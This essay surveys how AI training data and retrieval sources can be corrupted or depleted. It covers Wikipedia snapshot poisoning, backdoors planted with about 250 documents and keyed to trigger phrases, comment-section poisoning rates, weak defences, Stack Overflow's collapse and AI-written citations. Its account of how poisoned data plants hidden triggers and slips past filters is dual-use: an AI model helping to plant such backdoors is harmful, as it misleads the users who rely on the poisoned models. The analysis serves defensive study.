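Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, identified a weakness in how developers obtain Wikipedia. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers usually train on a snapshot, a copy of the encyclopedia from a particular time. If an attacker's false edit is live when Wikipedia makes the copy, it stays in the snapshot even after editors correct the page. The snapshot is a single point of failure because many developers download the same file.

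The copying schedule was predictable, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way. They warned Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for editors to remove bad edits before releasing the copy. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Later research examined how much false text an attacker would need. Most earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker must corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the percentage hardly mattered. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13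 billion parameters. A hundred corrupt documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The corrupt documents created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase in the prompt. The model produced gibberish after the phrase and behaved normally otherwise, so ordinary tests would miss the fault. The result means a source's share of the training data is a poor guide to the harm it could do. If 250 such documents entered an edition of Common Crawl, they could reach every developer that trained on that edition without filtering them out.

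This experiment is only weak evidence that a false belief about dishwashers could be planted the same way. The trigger phrase had no competing meaning in the rest of the text, whereas a false claim about a popular appliance competes with every accurate page about it. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. The largest model they tested was much smaller than today's leading ones.

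Much of the corrupt text would never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated what happens to comments planted on ordinary web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. About 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset.

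Genuine comments survived the filters only slightly more often than the planted text, at 7.2%, so the filters were discarding low-quality pages in general rather than detecting planted text in particular. Even 0.13% of Common Crawl is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia supplies to Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus, and the models picked up the preference. After a second stage of training on clean examples of helpful answers, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, but the larger ones kept less than 15%. This suggests that later training removes much of a planted opinion, though the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

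### Mistakes that nobody planted

A source can mislead AI systems even when nobody intends it to. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews retrieved an 11-year-old Reddit joke about adding glue to pizza sauce and presented it as advice. People reading the thread could see that it was a joke. It wasn't advertising anything, so a spam filter would have had no reason to remove it. As far as has been reported, only Google's product made this mistake, but it answered questions for a very large audience.

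More recently, Grokipedia copied a mistake from Wikipedia's article about an Indian power station. That mistake is harmless, but Grokipedia could copy a wrong drug dose in the same way. A reader who then compared the two encyclopedias would find that they agreed and might take this as confirmation.

Corrections spread more slowly than errors. When Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted pages on each of the four remaining days of measurement. A Reddit user who corrects a dangerous repair tip cannot make a chatbot discard the old version.

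### Whether a watched platform is safer

The five-assistant example assumes that a shared source is corrupt as often as a separate one, which may overstate how often large platforms are corrupt. Millions of people read Reddit and Wikipedia, and some report or fix problems. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* noted that upvotes and moderators who know their communities had made Reddit seem less vulnerable to AI spam than other social media.

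Suppose a monitored platform is corrupt 1% of the time and small sites are corrupt 5% of the time. Five assistants that share the platform will give an average of 0.05 wrong answers per question between them, compared with 0.25 if each relies on a different small site. But all five will be wrong together 1% of the time if they share the platform, compared with about 3 times in 10 million if they use different sites. For restaurant opening hours, fewer wrong answers overall is clearly better. For a false claim about a medicine, the joint failure may be worse, because a patient who asks a second assistant will get the same false claim.

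Small sites can be easy to corrupt. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that several popular image datasets still listed lapsed web addresses. For $60, someone could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. Nobody was monitoring those sites, so tampering would have gone unnoticed. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since added checks that a downloaded file matches the original.

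On the other hand, AI search rarely cites unknown sites, as the 40 unsuccessful posts on a self-hosted website suggest. A small site may be easy to corrupt but mislead almost nobody. A manipulator will choose Reddit over a small forum, even if it takes ten times the effort, if Reddit reaches more than ten times as many answers. Concentration therefore increases both the reward for corrupting a platform and the number of people guarding it.

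The quality of moderation also varies between pages on the same platform. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that well-organised Reddit communities do much more of their own moderation, while others keep upvoting low-credibility sources. They also describe one Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for more than a decade. The argument for watched platforms is therefore much weaker for obscure pages than for busy ones.

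### Sudden loss of access

Many AI systems can also fail at once if they lose access to a platform. If Reddit ended its licences or blocked crawlers with a login wall, every system that relied on its threads could lose them at about the same time. A change at a shared supplier can have the same effect. When Google limited the number of search results per request in September 2025, it may have cut off several companies that had been passing Reddit threads to ChatGPT.

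Losing a source is usually less dangerous than relying on a corrupt one, because the system can detect that a page is missing. If the shared source in the five-assistant example were offline 5% of the time, all five could report during those outages that they had no answer, instead of giving a wrong one. An outage becomes dangerous when an assistant substitutes an outdated fact from training or a weaker page without telling the user.

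Zhang and colleagues in effect tested such a loss when they blocked Co-STORM from using eight platforms with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The system used fewer pages per question, 10.2 instead of 12.5, and didn't search for replacements. Another AI model scored the reports for coverage, relevance, novelty and depth, and the average fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

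This is mildly reassuring about the general quality of the reports. But the researchers warn that the scores mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes and are not very sensitive to its sources.

### Cross-checking and other defences

AI systems could catch some errors by comparing sources before they answer. Deep-research agents run many searches and cite many pages, but differently worded searches often return the same threads, which leaves fewer independent sources to compare. Zhang and colleagues also found that none of the three open systems filtered out suspicious text within a page. OmniThink did somewhat better than the others because it selects only the passages most relevant to each part of its report, but this can still let through a well-written false recommendation if it is relevant.

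The researchers also tried automatic detection. One common method looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, since some attacks use garbled strings of words. It failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than real forum posts, so the filter would tend to discard the genuine posts. Comparing finished reports with clean ones also failed, because the false recommendation changed only a small part of the text.

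Asking a second model to judge every retrieved passage would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, or by 7% to 11% if it checked only user-generated pages. The researchers calculated this increase but didn't measure how many false passages the check would catch. Their simplest defence, blocking user-generated platforms, stops this kind of attack but also excludes the first-hand experience people share there.

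Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one site can contribute to an answer, giving less weight to very new posts, and looking for groups of similar posts that appear at the same time. They tested none of these ideas. Limiting each site's contribution would do little against a vendor that posts on five platforms in half an hour, and giving less weight to very new posts would worsen answers about yesterday's software update.

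Several pages may repeat one original, so counting sources isn't enough. If a Reddit tip also appears in a translated thread, a blog post and an AI-written encyclopedia, a system that looks for agreement will find four pages based on one person's experience. To get the benefit of independent sources, the system would have to trace each claim to its origin and count all the copies as one source.

A rule that every claim needs two independent sources would have blocked the advice to put glue in pizza sauce, but even if it worked reliably, it would also exclude a correct repair tip that only one person has ever posted. A system could instead give the tip and tell the user that it rests on a single post. This carries little risk when the tip is about a float switch, but may not be cautious enough when it is about a medicine.

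## What AI answers do to the platforms that supply them

An AI system can check one repair tip against another only if several people have posted about the same fault. Depletion would leave it with fewer posts to compare. The term means that AI answers reduce the visits and contributions that produce the content they draw on. The process would have five steps:

- An AI system answers a question.
- The person who asked doesn't visit the site that the answer came from.
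- Fewer newcomers discover the site and join it.
- Members write fewer posts.
- AI systems have to work from older and thinner material.

Each of these steps can happen without the next. People may read an AI answer and still click on its source, and a site can lose readers who would never have posted. The number of posts can also fall without much loss of visits if people keep reading a site but ask a chatbot their own questions.

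### From lost visits to lost posts

Suppose 1,000 people visit a repair forum in a day. Of these, 900 want a quick fact, and 1% of them write a post. The other 100 want to discuss a problem, and 40% of them write a post. The forum gets 9 + 40 = 49 posts.

If AI answers keep away half of the people who want a quick fact, visits fall by 45% but posts by only 9%. If they instead keep away half of those with a problem to discuss, posts fall by 41% and visits by only 5%. Traffic figures alone therefore can't show whether a forum is losing readers or the people who write its posts.

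The example covers only one day. Some people who come for a quick fact may return for years and eventually answer other people's questions, so if they stop coming, the forum could lose more posts later. A study of a few months would miss that later loss.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

AI answers reduce clicks. In a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, clicks on ordinary search results fell by 39.8% when Google showed an AI Overview, according to PPC Land's summary in *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Participants rated their searches no better with AI Overviews than without them.

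The measured effect on Wikipedia is much smaller. Google gave AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but waited longer in Germany and France. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this difference to compare visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. By the end of 2024, English articles had lost 5.45% of these visits relative to German ones and 4.82% relative to French ones. The loss was about 100 million visits a month.

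Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search fell by 12% to 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because Google brought AI Overviews to Britain, India and four other countries that August. The data end before Google launched the more conversational AI Mode.

Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% over a year, according to PPC Land, but its total traffic rose because crawlers fetched more pages.

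There is much less evidence about editors. A single count of just over 600,000 recent editors can't show a trend. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia began to fall in 2007, while its readership was still growing. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) attributes the decline largely to experienced editors and automated tools rejecting newcomers' work.

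Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied whether ChatGPT affected recently created, popular Wikipedia articles. The articles that most resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than the others. People may also have edited them less, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the evidence for this as weaker. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's first 25 years, notes that even the direct effect of language models on page views remains uncertain. On present evidence, AI answers have reduced Wikipedia's readership, but it is unclear whether they have also reduced its number of editors.

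### The collapse in Stack Overflow questions

Stack Overflow is the strongest case of depletion. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

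Monthly questions fell by 47% in the eight years before ChatGPT and by 99% in the four years after it. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the decline since 2014 was probably steeper. The count for a given month also varies with the date of the query. For July 2026, PPC Land found 1,442 questions and Cornelißen later found 1,175.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), the best-known early study, estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to comparison sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. The comparison sites were Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found the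 largest drops in posts about the most widely used programming languages.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that this comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed only at Stack Overflow. For example, the site banned AI-written posts shortly after ChatGPT's release. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites research showing that both questions and answers declined after such bans, so some of the 25% may be due to the ban.

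Stack Overflow also had older problems. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, got no response or received negative votes without explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* reports that around 2020, programmers began moving to groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions felt easier. These problems explain the slow decline before 2022 better than the collapse after it, since the site still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022. But unfriendly moderation may have made people quicker to leave once chatbots offered an alternative.

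Questions on Stack Overflow fell much faster than visits. In 2023 the company said its traffic was down by about 5%, according to Gergely's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* It received 41% fewer questions that year than in 2022. Programmers were still reading the site but asking more of their questions elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about which users left. One study found the decline concentrated among newer users. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an increasing rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both findings could be right if newcomers stopped asking questions first, leaving experts with fewer to answer.

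The questions people still post are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mainly about the programming language Python, posted from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Easier questions declined mostly in subjects that already had many posts for chatbots to learn from, while rarer subjects made up a growing share of questions.

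Chatbots seem to have taken difficult questions from Stack Overflow as well as easy ones. Difficult questions now make up a larger share of the total, but the total fell by about 96%. If Python's shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from roughly 16,400 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, a drop of 86%.

In October 2026, Stack Overflow responded to reports of its death by saying that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). In the company's survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions, though developers also reported using it to check AI answers.

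The company is right about its archive, which still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But those answers can't cover software that doesn't exist yet. AI developers can partly make up for missing posts with documentation and public code, but nobody knows how much of the gap these can fill.

Cornelißen points out that a question to an AI agent is private, so the next person with the same problem can't find the answer. The AI company may be able to keep the conversation and learn from it. In that case the knowledge is in one company's records instead of on a public site, and rival developers can't use it.

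### Reddit's record revenue and falling search visits

Reddit hasn't had the fall in posts that Stack Overflow has. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law or computer faults with 90 hobby communities, where members mostly share projects and photographs. They counted posts from December 2022 to May 2023 and in the same months a year earlier. Posts to the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error ruled out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

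They also repeated the calculation at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. The calculation often produced apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. Posts to communities for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

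The main comparison covers only the first six months of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used it. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) studies Google's AI Overviews in a later period, using data on 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. Google doesn't allow these summaries to cite Reddit's adult communities, so the paper uses those communities as a comparison group.

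Zhang and colleagues found that after AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in non-adult communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. They found no clear effect on new posts. The gains were more than twice as large in communities based on personal experience as in those based on facts. They suggest that a summary can settle a factual question but leaves people wanting to read a discussion.

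The gain in experience-based communities largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. The comparison is imperfect because anything that reduced activity only in adult communities would look like growth everywhere else. Still, it suggests that the effect of an AI answer depends on how the product presents it as well as on its content.

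Reddit's total revenue reached $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, 53% more than a year earlier, and its advertising revenue was its highest ever (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*). In the letter to shareholders that reported these results, Reddit also said that visits from search engines had fallen "meaningfully". In October they fell by more than a million a week on average, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Reddit warned that if this continued, its 130 million daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter.

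Reddit's revenue can grow while search visits fall because it earns most of its money from people who log in or use the app, and their numbers were still growing. The fall was mainly in logged-out visitors, who can't post, so Reddit may lose millions of daily users before it loses many posts. The greater risk is that fewer new members will join, since some first find Reddit through a search. The planned test of a site open only to logged-in users could add to that risk.

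Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said his leading explanation for the decline was Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that AI Mode "does not drive traffic". He has a reason to stress this while Reddit negotiates with Google. He also said that Google now ranks machine-translated pages lower, which mainly matters outside the United States. But Reddit's daily users fell by 5% from the previous quarter in the United States and rose by 3% elsewhere, so translation can't explain the American decline. Reddit didn't say how much either change contributed.

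The revenue and traffic figures don't show how many people are still writing useful posts. The two studies of posting mostly cover periods before the sharp fall in referrals.

### When AI systems cite AI-written text

The number of posts on a platform can also stay steady while people write fewer of them. Suppose a chatbot uses a forum thread to answer a question about dishwashers, a user pastes the answer into a new thread, and another chatbot cites that thread. The forum has another post but no new first-hand information about dishwashers. If the first answer was wrong, the mistake now seems to have two sources.

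Some AI-written text has reached the platforms. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared Stack Overflow in the years before and after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly asked questions began to write more answers. Those answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and question askers were less likely to accept them. Established answerers wrote fewer answers. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that AI writes a growing share of the text in new Wikipedia articles.

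Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-detection software on 274,411 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and from 2024–25. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. That difference is too small to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit. They found no such difference in comments. Comparing the two groups can't measure the total amount of AI text, because any increase they share cancels out.

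In a May 2026 audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often AI search engines cite AI-written pages. They put 712 English questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the websites ordinary users see. The 432 questions about politics and health came from real users of AI search tools, and the 280 about the environment came from users of a climate chatbot.

The answers cited 26,266 different pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos extracted text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed 3,056 of these, or about 16%, as AI-written. Such pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's.

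By subject, the share was 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics, but the paper's introduction says the environment had the highest share. A later passage says one in five sources was AI-written, but the paper's own counts give about one in six.

Detection errors probably make the 16% too low. Pangram correctly classified 200 human and 200 AI texts in a controlled test. But if AI wrote all 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, Pangram missed 31.4% of them. False alarms are a smaller concern, because a perfect score on 200 human texts is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would account for only about 240 of the 3,056 pages.

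The leading platforms supplied few of the AI-written pages. Pangram classed 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages (1.3%) and 61 of 520 Reddit pages (12%) as AI-written, but it flagged all 62 pages from iere.org, an environmental site, and all 41 from biologyinsights.com. According to the paper, the 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages, although its counts for just four of those sites add up to 4.3%. By either figure, almost all of the AI-written pages came from sites that AI systems cite less often.

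An engine that cited a wider range of little-known sites would depend less on Reddit and Wikipedia, but it would probably cite more AI-written pages. Wikipedia's low share of AI-written text suggests that its editors remove a lot of it or discourage people from adding it.

An AI-written page may be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether these were. Their audit also doesn't show where the pages got their information, so it is evidence that AI systems cite AI-written text, but not that the same claims are circulating in a loop. Grokipedia, which copied a mistake from Wikipedia, is a clearer example of how such a loop could begin.

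### Model collapse

AI-written pages can also end up in training data. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality when developers train models on earlier models' output. Rare facts and unusual wording tend to disappear first, because a model produces them less often than people do, which leaves even fewer examples in the next model's training data.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model over several rounds, each time on text from the previous version. The model became steadily worse at predicting human writing. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when each round added AI text to the human text instead of replacing it.

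These experiments show that replacing human writing with unfiltered AI text is harmful, but they don't establish that leading models will collapse, because developers keep their old archives, filter new pages and choose synthetic text deliberately. Even without a collapse, AI systems could lack information about new products.

### Whether licence fees sustain supply

Data licences could in principle counter depletion by paying for the content that AI systems use, but the platforms generally don't share the fees with the people who write the posts. The money can therefore help only indirectly, by funding servers, moderation tools and spam filters.

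Licence fees have not stopped the decline in questions on Stack Overflow. The site received 398,648 questions in 2024, the year of its licensing deals with Google and OpenAI, then 108,981 in 2025, a fall of 73%, and only 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026. The decline might have been worse without the fees, but paying the company gives programmers no new reason to post questions in public when a chatbot will answer them in seconds.

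Many contributors want something other than money. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit's programming communities, and attributed the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. If they are right, readers and replies may do more than a licence fee to keep people posting. The rise in Reddit comments after Google introduced AI Overviews is consistent with this, because Google was sending people to discussions they could join.

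Paying contributors directly might work better, but nobody seems to have tested whether a share of AI fees would bring back people who have stopped posting. A payment for each post would also reward anyone who pasted in hundreds of AI-written answers. To prevent that, a platform would have to judge which posts were useful and which people had written themselves.

Licensing fees may also shrink when a platform most needs them. A renewed licence mainly covers new posts, so a site that receives fewer than 1,000 questions a month has little to sell. AI developers share an interest in supporting platforms earlier, but each has an incentive to leave that to the others. For example, if Google sent more readers to Reddit and they wrote better posts, OpenAI could use those posts too.
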